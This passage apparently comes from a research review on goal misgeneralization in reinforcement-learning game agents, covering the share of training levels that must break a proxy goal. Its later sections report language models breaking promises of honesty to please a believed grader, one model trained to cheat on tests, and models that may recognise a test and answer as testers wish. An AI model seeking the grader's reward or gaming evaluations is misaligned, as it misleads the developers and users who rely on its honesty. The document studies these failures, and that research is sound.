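The gap is at most α, which is no larger than ε, so the proxy policy counts as good enough. In the new mixture, it loses more than C in a share β of levels and nothing in the rest, so its shortfall is more than β × C.

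For example, suppose α and ε are both 1%, every new level is distinguishing, and C is 0.9. A policy could then come within 0.01 of the best return in training and lose more than 0.9 afterwards.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that training will produce it. A policy that always pursues the cheese is also within ε of the best, and so are many policies that sometimes go for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they don't model which of these policies a network tends to learn.

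### A sharper condition

The theorem also doesn't imply that an α above ε is safe. Its proof allows for the worst case, in which the proxy policy earns nothing in distinguishing levels and the best policy earns 1. In practice the proxy policy often earns something there, so it can still be within ε of the best policy when α is above ε.

The exact condition follows from regret, or lost return. Where a policy can see the whole level, one policy can be the best in every level at once. The total shortfall is then just the average regret over all levels. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly has no regret in non-distinguishing levels. If its average regret in distinguishing levels is G, its shortfall is

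(1 − α) × 0 + α × G = α × G,

and it is within ε of the best exactly when α × G ≤ ε.

In CoinRun, G is at most about 0.41, ignoring that some coins are out of view. With an ε of 1%, the proxy is therefore good enough up to an α of 2.4%. Yet the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained at 2% ignored the coin much less often than those trained at 0%. Training can move an agent away from a proxy that loses very little reward, even when the proxy is good enough under the theorem.

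The measured thresholds suggest that ε also varies between games. In Cheese on a Dish, agents generalized well at an α of 1%, where following the proxy would have lost them about 0.9% of the achievable rewards. In Cheese in the Corner, an α of 3% was too low for agents to generalize well, even though following the proxy would have lost them about 2.5%. Both games used the same training method and number of steps, so if ε were a fixed property of the method, training that corrected the smaller loss should also have corrected the larger one. The amount of return an agent leaves uncollected seems to depend on how hard it is to get, which in Cheese in the Corner includes learning new routes.

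### Is it the fraction or the number that matters?

A training run in the cheese games covers its 1.56 million levels in about 6,100 rounds of PPO. The table shows how many distinguishing levels the agent gets at each α.

| α | Distinguishing levels in total | Average per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | 26 | 100% |
| 1% | 15,600 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 0.26 | 23% |
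| 0.01% | 156 | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| 0.001% | 16 | 0.0026 | 0.26% |

At the smallest fraction, the agent gets a distinguishing level about once in 390 rounds. PPO goes over each round's data five times and then discards it. In these experiments, it also removed the incentive to change a move's probability by more than 10% in one round. If the mouse started out turning towards the cheese 1% of the time and each of the 16 distinguishing levels raised that by the full 10%, it would finish at only about 4.6% (0.01 × 1.1^16). At an α of 1%, more than 5,000 rounds give the mouse such a correction.

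Longer training increases the number of distinguishing levels without changing the fraction. Whether that is as good as a larger fraction depends on what the ordinary levels do in the meantime. Suppose each distinguishing level moves the network by an average of g towards the intended goal, and each ordinary level moves it by about σ (sigma) in a random direction. After N levels, the corrections add up to αN × g, while the random movements add up to about √N × σ. The ratio between them is

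α × √N × (g / σ).

If α were a tenth as large, the agent would need a hundred times as many levels to reach the same ratio, and would see ten times as many distinguishing levels. But if ordinary levels hardly change the network once the agent is competent, the only randomness comes from the distinguishing levels. The ratio then depends on αN, the number of distinguishing levels, so with a tenth of the α the agent would need only ten times as much training.

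Nobody appears to have measured which case applies in these games. In Cheese on a Dish, agents at an α of 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps, so the fraction alone doesn't determine the outcome.

### When would an agent give up the proxy?

Theorem 1 leaves open which of the nearly optimal policies an agent will learn. The trade-off between regret and complexity that Elliott and colleagues describe gives an answer for their idealized learner. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks in which many different settings produce the same behavior. After n episodes, this learner favors the policy with the lowest value of

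n × regret + λ × log n,

where λ (lambda) measures the policy's complexity. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so any regret eventually outweighs the advantage of being simple.

Apply this to a proxy policy with an average regret of α × G and an intended policy with no regret but a complexity that is higher by D. The learner prefers the proxy as long as

α × n < (D / G) × log n.

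The left side is the number of distinguishing episodes so far. The right side changes slowly because it is logarithmic. If an agent gave up the proxy after a million episodes, an agent with one-tenth the α would do so after about 11.8 million, having seen only 18% more distinguishing episodes. For this learner, the number of distinguishing episodes matters much more than their fraction.

Dividing the same inequality by n and multiplying by G gives α × G < D × log n / n. This has the form of the sharper condition, with ε, the loss that the learner tolerates, equal to D × log n / n. This loss shrinks as training goes on, and it is larger when the intended policy is much more complex than the proxy. That could explain why training tolerated a larger loss in Cheese in the Corner than in Cheese on a Dish, but nobody has compared the complexity of the policies in those two games.

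Experiments by Elliott and colleagues support the general picture. Across 25 training runs with an α of 60%, estimated complexity averaged about 28 while the mouse moved up and left at random, 126 while it headed for the top left, and 329 once it went straight to the cheese.

The formula is much worse at predicting when the change happens. The last two estimates give a D of about 203. A mouse in the middle phase misses the cheese in about 71% of random placements, which makes G about 0.62 after discounting. With an α of 60%, the idealized learner would switch to the cheese after about 4,600 episodes. In the training run that the researchers describe in detail, the mouse had still not switched after 2,000 updates of 9,600 episodes each, or about 19 million episodes. Part of the gap may come from units, since the theory contains a constant for how heavily each episode counts, and this calculation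 sets it to 1. Ordinary training also changes a network in small steps, while the idealized learner can jump to any setting.

A wrong constant would not explain how the timing varied with α. In the formula Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, each extra 10 percentage points of α delayed the move from the first phase to the second by about 69 updates. Yet they reason that a larger α gives the mouse more incentive to leave the first phase, so one would expect it to leave sooner. The fit doesn't cover the later switch to the cheese, and some runs skipped the second phase. They tested only values of α from 40% to 70%, far above the fractions at which agents in the maze games kept pursuing the proxy.

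## What raises or lowers the fraction needed?

The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs depends on how it is trained and what it observes. In Cheese on a Dish, agents needed about 1% with ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a smaller share was enough when they trained agents for longer or made the dish less prominent in the agents' input. Choosing training levels by how much return the agent loses on them helped far more. With the best version of that method, agents learned the intended goal even at 0.001%, the smallest nonzero share the researchers tested.

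### Training for longer

The figure of 1% for Cheese on a Dish applies to agents trained for 200 million steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained three agents at each α for 1,500 million steps with domain randomization, testing them every 100 million. At an α of 0.1%, the agents still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training.

The estimated threshold would therefore be above 0.1% if training stopped at 200 million steps, but 0.1% or lower if training continued for much longer. A threshold means little without the training length. The researchers see the effect of training length as consistent with Theorem 1, because longer training brings an agent closer to the best possible return and so lowers ε.

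At smaller fractions, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, these agents generalized worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

Agents trained at smaller fractions still saw many distinguishing levels eventually. At 128 steps per level, 1,500 million steps cover about 11.7 million levels. When α is 0.03%, about 3,500 of those are distinguishing, as many as an agent at 0.1% sees in 450 million steps. If only the number of distinguishing levels mattered, an agent at 0.03% should also have been giving up the dish by 1,500 million steps.

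The results fit better if ordinary levels keep disturbing the network between corrections. Progress then depends on α × √N, where N is the number of levels, so training for 1,500 million steps at α = 0.03% gives a slightly lower value than 200 million steps at 0.1%. This comparison is rough because the researchers report the results as curves. A simpler explanation is that an agent that has gone to the dish for hundreds of millions of steps may hardly ever try the cheese, which leaves PPO with no successes to reinforce.

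### How prominent the proxy is

The agent's input for Cheese on a Dish marks the cheese in one yes-or-no grid and the dish in six identical grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's grid to make agents more likely to pursue the dish and the failure easier to see. Apart from this repetition and the reward, the two objects are interchangeable.

The researchers then varied the number of dish grids from 1 to 24, at four values of α from 0.03% to 1%, with three agents per combination. With a single dish grid, agents trained by domain randomization were somewhat robust even at small α. Extra dish grids made them much more likely to pursue the dish. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on the choice of six dish grids.

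The two-number model from the previous section suggests why the extra grids matter. Suppose the network adds up the signals from the cheese grid and the dish grids. In ordinary levels the cheese and the dish share a square, so all these grids are active together and training strengthens each equally. With six dish grids, the dish gets six sevenths of the attraction. The last column below gives the chance, under this model, that an agent goes to the cheese when the objects are apart, if it succeeds in 99% of ordinary levels and has had no correction yet.

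| Dish grids | Dish's share of the attraction | Chance of going to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 9% |
| 6 | 86% | 3.6% |
| 12 | 92% | 2.0% |
| 24 | 96% | 1.4% |

An agent that goes to the cheese in only 3.6% of distinguishing levels has few chances to learn that doing so earns a reward. A real network combines its inputs in many layers, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

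The first row also suggests that some of the robustness at small α in the single-grid result could be luck. With one dish grid, ordinary levels give an agent no reason to prefer either object, so even an agent that had never seen a distinguishing level would have an even chance of preferring the cheese.

The intended goal can also be hard to see. In one of the 2022 maze experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time and gems invisible about 20% of the time. CoinRun has a similar imbalance between its small coin and tall end wall, but nobody appears to have tested whether agents need fewer randomized levels when the coin is bigger.

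### How much a detour costs

Elliott and colleagues varied the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. They trained 14 or 15 agents for each combination of three discount factors (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99) and four values of α from 40% to 70%.

With a factor closer to 1, the mouse moved up and left at random for longer before it started passing through the cheese on its way to the corner. In the fitted formula, raising the factor from 0.98 to 0.99 delayed this change by about 755 updates, while raising α by 10 percentage points delayed it by 69. With a factor of 0.99 and an α of 60% or 70%, the mouse went from random moves to pursuing the cheese without a corner-seeking phase.

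The discount factor determines how much reward an agent loses by taking a detour. Twenty extra steps reduce the reward by 46% at a discount factor of 0.97, 33% at 0.98 and 18% at 0.99. At 0.999, the value that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, they reduce it by only 2%, so training in Cheese in the Corner hardly discourages a mouse from visiting the corner before it fetches the cheese.

A lower discount factor might reduce the fraction needed, since each distinguishing level would penalize the detour more. But it would also shrink the reward for distant cheese, which could make long routes harder to learn. Nobody appears to have repeated the sweep of small fractions at different discount factors.

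### Choosing levels by regret

Domain randomization keeps training the agent on levels it has already mastered. Another method is to select levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has a regret of nearly 1 when it could have reached cheese elsewhere, and nearly 0 when the cheese is in the corner. Selecting for high regret therefore picks out distinguishing levels without the researcher needing to know what the proxy is.

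Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two algorithms that do this. The simpler one is a version of prioritized level replay (PLR):

1. Generate 256 new levels, a share α of them from the distinguishing generator, and have the agent play them without learning from them.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level.
3. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 and discard the rest.
4. In other rounds, draw 256 levels from the store, favoring those with high regret. Train the agent on them with PPO and update the regret estimates.

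On average, PLR runs two rounds of generating levels for each round of training. The second algorithm, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), runs one. After each training round, ACCEL also copies that round's levels and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. The agent then plays the edited levels, and ACCEL stores those with high regret.

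PLR benefits slightly from generating more levels. Over 200 million training steps it generates about 3.1 million, so at an α of 0.1% about 3,100 of them are distinguishing levels, twice as many as with domain randomization. It benefits more from being able to replay a level for as long as the agent keeps failing there. The extra play roughly doubled the training time per run in the cheese games, to 80 minutes.

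The researchers ran each algorithm with two ways of estimating regret. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations prevented goal misgeneralization at an α of 1%, where domain randomization failed, and some still worked at smaller fractions. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest, and was robust in all three games at every positive α tested.

In the cheese games, ACCEL generates only about 16 distinguishing levels per training run when α is 0.001%. But the edits in the main experiments never move the cheese, so if a level has the cheese away from the corner, its edited copies do too. One such level can therefore lead to many similar ones in the store.

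Further experiments tested how much this copying matters by changing how the copies were edited. In one variant, the last edit to each copy put the cheese in the corner with probability 1 − α and at a random spot otherwise. This variant did worse because copies of a distinguishing level usually became ordinary again. In another, about 35% of copies did not receive such edits, and the results fell in between. When the last edit always moved the cheese to a random spot, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at an α of 0, because the edits supplied the distinguishing levels that the generator lacked.

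In nearly every case, the algorithms selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. This reduced the fraction that the generator had to supply, but the agent still trained on a larger fraction. These results therefore don't mean that an agent can learn the intended goal when only 0.001% of the levels it trains on are distinguishing.

### When the regret estimates are wrong

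Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. In the cheese games, a program can calculate this from the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it has to compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. For most tasks outside simple games, nobody can calculate the best return.

The other estimate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used is the highest return the agent has ever had in a level minus its current average there. It needs no such calculation, and it works if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. But if a mouse always runs to the corner and has never touched the cheese in some level, its highest return and average are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The algorithm treats the level as if the mouse had mastered it.

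Keys and Chests is especially prone to this problem because lucky successes are rare when a level has only three chests. Suppose a mouse has never opened more than one chest in such a level and now averages 0.8. Its estimated regret is 0.2, although its true regret is about 2.2. In an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5, so the algorithm prioritizes the ordinary level.

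With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, and it no longer favored the distinguishing levels. PLR was less affected. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater ability to change the mix of levels became a disadvantage, since misleading estimates could shift the mix further in the wrong direction.

### What minimax regret guarantees

PLR and ACCEL approximate minimax regret, the goal of finding a policy that minimizes the highest average regret over all mixtures of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy sees the whole level and comes within ε of this minimum, its average return in any new mixture is within ε of the best possible.

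A single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every mixture, including the new one. This proof doesn't use α, the share of distinguishing levels in the original generator.

In practice α still matters, because the algorithms have to find the distinguishing levels before they can train on them. As α fell, the algorithms selected fewer of these levels, and all but the strongest combination eventually failed. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels.

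The guarantee is weaker in CoinRun because the agent sees only part of the level, which makes some regret irreducible. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent's regret is no higher in any level than the highest irreducible regret, the algorithm selects only levels where regret can't fall any further. Suppose a CoinRun agent has an irreducible regret of 0.3 in some levels and a regret of 0.25 in others because it ignores a visible coin. The algorithm would keep selecting the first kind, and the agent might never learn to go for the visible coin.

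### The same training can produce different goals

Even when all these factors are fixed, agents trained with different random seeds can learn different goals, which makes a threshold harder to measure. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek studied this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. They used only 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics chip.

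In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels, each with a yellow gem and a red line. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference.

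Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, but several had no preference, though they still navigated well. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. In a version with plain black backgrounds, 100 newly trained agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line.

None of these agents had trained on levels that distinguished between the two test objects, which is like training at an α of 0. Distinguishing levels push every agent towards the same goal, which should make agents more alike. But near a threshold the push is barely strong enough, so some agents may give up the proxy while others keep it. Seeds can matter even at large fractions. When Elliott and colleagues trained agents at an α of 70% and a discount factor of 0.98, some went through the corner-seeking phase and others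 skipped it.

A handful of agents can easily miss this kind of variation. If a share f of agents trained in a certain way would pursue the proxy, the chance that k of them all turn out well is

(1 − f)^k.

If the failure rate f is 30%, three agents would all turn out well 34% of the time, and eight would 6% of the time. For settings where every agent turned out well, the last column of the table uses the same formula to give the highest failure rate that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time.

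| Experiment | Agents per setting | Failure rate that a perfect result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, share of randomized levels (Langosco and colleagues) | Not reported | – |
| Maze, size of the cheese's region (Langosco and colleagues) | 1 | 95% |
| CoinRun, range of coin positions (Shah and colleagues) | 10 | 26% |
| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 8 | 31% |
| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 5 | 45% |
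| Cheese on a Dish, including training length and dish grids (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 3 | 63% |
| Cheese in the Corner without walls (Elliott and colleagues) | 14 or 15 | 18–19% |
| Color and shape (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | 100 (512 in one experiment) | 3% (0.6%) |

The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish comes from three agents at each fraction. Even if all three generalized perfectly at 1%, more than half of agents trained the same way could still pursue the dish.

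As in the CoinRun sweep, an average also can't show whether every agent has half-learned the intended goal or only some have learned it fully. Individual results for a few dozen agents at each fraction near the threshold would distinguish these cases. At 40 minutes per run, training 30 agents at each of five fractions would take about 100 hours on one chip.

### Factors that nobody has varied

No published study appears to have measured how the fraction needed depends on network size. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the picture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues used networks of the same basic design. A larger network might learn to recognize a rare coin from fewer examples. If the training levels repeat, as in CoinRun, it might also more easily memorize the exceptions and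 keep running right everywhere else.

The effect of the learning algorithm is unclear. Researchers have used PPO, V-MPO and REINFORCE, but they changed the game or the way they moved the goal at the same time. No one has isolated the effect of the bonus for varied moves either, which could lower the fraction needed by helping an agent find a moved goal by chance more often.

Langosco and colleagues suggested that future work should study which proxies agents are most likely to learn, since this may show which kinds of variation in the levels are most useful. The effect of when agents see the rare levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy is also untested. A researcher could give every agent the same number of these levels, but show them to one group at the start of training, another at the end and a third throughout. If the early group pursued the proxy much less often than the late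 group, that would suggest that preventing a proxy goal takes fewer of these levels than correcting one the agent has already learned.

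## What do these results imply for agents whose proxy goals are not known in advance?

The game experiments suggest a hopeful argument about larger systems. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly weakened a proxy goal with almost no downside. The training data for real systems varies in thousands of ways that nobody planned, so ordinary training should prevent many proxy goals before anyone has thought of them.

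Part of this argument is sound. PPO could correct the agent's tendency to run right without anyone identifying it, as long as training included levels where running right earned less reward. The same process would have corrected any other aim that missed the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also don't assume that designers know the proxy.

A designer could break many proxies at once and still leave many levels unchanged. Suppose the designer lists 50 features of a game that never change, and then changes each one independently in 2% of levels. More than a third of the levels would still have all 50 features in their usual state (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). But the designer would need the list, and 2% might be too little. Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%, and at that rate only about 0.5% of levels would be unchanged.

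### What the game designers already had

The researchers who moved the coin knew that their agent might be learning to run right instead of to reach the coin, so they could build levels where running right failed and the reward was still given for reaching the coin. A designer who doesn't know the proxy has to hope that the training levels happen to include some where the proxy fails and the reward is correct.

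Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their approach requires that designers be able to train the agent in a distinguishing level once they have identified it, and that the reward there reliably favor the intended goal. They argue that the first requirement is often realistic, because simulators and models that generate environments let designers train agents in a very wide range of situations.

The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that the simulator can produce. If neither the level generator nor the edits can move the cheese, a search for high-regret levels will not find one that penalizes going to the corner.

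### Does ordinary variety include the right kind?

Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data as a natural remedy, and it works in their Monster Gridworld. In this game, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples.

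Training on 100-step episodes fixed the shield problem. Those agents were sometimes without monsters during training, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes. A designer could have lengthened the episodes for an unrelated reason and removed the problem without noticing, as the hopeful argument would lead us to expect.

The agents trained on short episodes had been rewarded for eating some apples, but never for collecting shields. Shah and colleagues point out that training therefore contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. There was too little of it to matter, and the agents ended up somewhere between the two goals.

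In another of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Training varied the order and whether the partner was present, but the partner was always right. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe that it was losing points. The developers had not built this agent to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. The researchers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but that remedy becomes obvious only after the failure.

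Shah and colleagues argue that the main difficulty with relying on diverse training data is that designers would have to anticipate every kind of variation that matters. They note that even image classification training sets often lack the relevant variety, and that features of the whole world, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, are harder still to vary. They imagine an AI assistant that schedules a user's social life before COVID-19 and learns to book restaurants rather than whatever the user prefers. Millions of bookings with different friends, times and cuisines would not correct it if every meeting took place in a restaurant, for the same reason that 100,000 CoinRun levels did not correct an agent whose coin was always at the end.

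A defender of the hopeful argument could reply that some users must have preferred video calls even before the pandemic. The argument relies on accidental exceptions like these, and 1% of bookings might be enough. Nobody knows how often real data contain enough of them. Shah and colleagues can't say either, since they designed many of their examples to fail.

There is a better reply. A proxy survives training because it rarely costs the agent anything, so if the agent later works in the same mix of situations, the proxy will rarely cost anything there either. With α and β as the shares of distinguishing situations during and after training, and G as the average loss from following the proxy in one, the agent loses

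α × G in training and β × G afterwards.

If α is 0.1% and G is 0.9, the training loss is 0.0009. The later loss is the same if β is also 0.1%, but it is 0.81 if the world changes and β rises to 90%. The surviving proxies are therefore harmless on average until circumstances change, unless a single failure can do great damage.

Agents can also change the circumstances themselves, as the ones that destroyed all the monsters did. In Tree Gridworld, another game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so bad at chopping that more chopping was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. It had to deplete the forest before its experience could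 distinguish chopping as much as possible from chopping sustainably. In versions where a cleared forest could not grow back, the agent destroyed it permanently.

### Breaking one proxy can leave another

Random coin positions penalize an agent for running right, but not for pursuing the coin's yellow color or round shape, which are the same in every level. An agent that pursues anything yellow earns the same reward as one that pursues coins, whether the coin has been moved in 2% of levels or in all of them.

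The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced to describe natural selection, expresses this compactly. The part of the change in a trait's average that comes from selection is

covariance(trait, fitness) / average fitness.

If we treat reward as fitness, moving the coin lowers the covariance between running right and reward. But going to yellow things and going to coins are the same behavior in every training level, so they have the same covariance with reward and training strengthens both. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to small language models and describes traits that spread because they correlate with reward, even though the reward doesn't target them.

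Brown and Young's maze agents could learn to value either the color or the shape of the goal object. In tests with other objects, shape generally mattered more than color. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least, so an agent trained to reach a black cross would probably choose a red cross over a black ring. Koch and colleagues' earlier maze agent seemed to favor color over shape, so a designer can't use a general rule to predict which feature an agent will learn to value.

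More variation can remove these proxies too, but each change removes only some of them. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the designer adds a worthless red ring to some mazes. Training now discourages going to anything red, because the agent wastes steps on the ring, but an agent that goes to any cross still earns the full reward.

The designer also has to decide which variations leave the goal unchanged. An agent trained to reach a yellow line may prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines, because the same behavior would be correct if the designer wanted yellow things. The training reward was consistent with both goals, so only the designer can say which one the varied levels should reward.

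### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

In the games, a short program checked whether the agent had touched the coin or the cheese, and it worked equally well wherever the object was placed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly the unusual cases where the intended goal and a proxy differ.

Suppose that in a share e of distinguishing levels, the reward mistakenly pays for the proxy instead of the intended goal. An agent that pursues the intended goal then earns more than one that pursues the proxy by

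α × (1 − e) − α × e = α × (1 − 2e).

If α is 2% and a quarter of these levels have the wrong reward, the advantage is 1%, the same as with half as many of these levels and no mistakes. The advantage disappears if half of them have the wrong reward, and training favors the proxy if more than half do. More data of the same kind would not help, because the number of errors would grow in proportion.

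An agent that pursued whatever was rewarded in each level would do even better. It would earn the full reward everywhere and beat the agent with the intended goal by α × e, or 0.5% in this example. That difference may be large enough to affect which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, ignoring a moved coin reduced an agent's return by about 0.8% at a randomized fraction of 2%, and agents trained at that fraction ignored the coin much less often. If the reward is always correct, the two agents earn the same in every level, so varying the levels more cannot separate them by reward.

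### Can varied training favor a proxy?

A CoinRun agent sees only a picture of the game, so it cannot reason about how its reward is produced. Language models can reason about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They cite the CoinRun agent as a familiar case of the right output for the wrong reason. Adding levels where running right fails can break the agent's habit of running right, but they argue that this remedy may not work on a reward-seeking model, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on any new task too.

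Because such a model may look just like one that does what its developers want, the researchers changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then did coding tasks in which they could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the task.

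The models were saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers during training, though the strength of the trend varied by task. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so general suggestibility would not explain the shift toward the grader.

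These results show that a proxy can grow stronger during training that rewards it at least as much as the intended goal. They don't show that variety was the cause, because the researchers compared earlier and later versions from one run and did not change how varied its tasks were. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported that the effect did not appear when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it limits how far the o3 result generalizes but doesn't overturn it.

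In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They test it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

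This could happen because spreading the same number of training episodes over more environments gives each environment-specific habit fewer chances to improve. With a million episodes in one environment, such a habit gets up to a million chances. If those episodes are split evenly over 1,000 environments, it gets only 1,000, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets the full million.

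*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simpler model of the same process, reaches a similar hypothesis. In its model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if training covers enough environments. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. The model assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as skills specific to each one.

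There is some evidence that thinking about the grader can raise a model's training reward. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in its model Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

If the prediction is right, varied training would remove proxies that work in only one game, such as running right, but make proxies that work in all of the games more common. The hopeful argument would then hold only for the first kind.

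However, the prediction doesn't imply that reward-seeking must win. Doing what the person who set the task wants also works across environments, provided that the rewards match what people want. Where they don't match, reward-seeking gains an advantage. Consistent with this, Højmark and colleagues also found that an open model trained to cheat on tests for higher reward shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

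Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is that developers can use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model that an otherwise unwanted behavior is acceptable during training. A model that follows instructions then loses little or no reward by being well-behaved. Højmark and colleagues agree that this can partly help, but note that it can still lead to unwanted behavior in new situations.

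### When no training level separates the goals

If designers can't produce any distinguishing levels before deploying an agent, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest starting from other assumptions, such as that the agent can ask an expert for help. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state led it to ask only after it had already made a mistake.

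In CoinRun, asking for help late does little harm, because the coin is still there when the agent reaches the wall. In Tree Gridworld without regrowth, the forest would already be gone by the time the agent asked. Asking for help works best when the agent can recognize an unfamiliar situation in advance, but an agent that has learned to ignore the coin may not recognize a coin in the wrong place as unfamiliar.

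Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all perform well in training and asking a human whenever they disagree. Whether this works depends on how much the models' goals differ. In the color experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, one set of agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. Five such agents would disagree about 94% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5^5). In CoinRun without randomization, agents from different random seeds all learned to run right, so five of them would agree to run past the coin and the system wouldn't ask a human. Shah and colleagues also warn that requiring every model to agree could make the system too cautious to be useful.

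The ACE agent that Armstrong and colleagues built is an option when designers can reach levels that distinguish between candidate goals but have no reward for them. A person chooses once between two candidate goals, so the agent doesn't need a reward in every rare level. The agent still had to visit those levels, and the person had to recognize the right goal from a picture.

Researchers can test for a proxy without building a distinguishing environment by using invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to give the model beliefs under which the two goals favor different actions. Højmark and colleagues preferred this to stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. But they had to know which proxy they were looking for before they could write the documents.

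Brown and Young try to predict proxies from an agent's training history instead. They use the hidden numbers from their simulated training to calculate which objects an agent will choose in mazes it has never seen. The method was accurate even for kinds of training history they had not used to fit it. A designer can use it to find a preference nobody had suspected, as long as the model includes the preferred feature. In these mazes, the possible features were a handful of colors and shapes.
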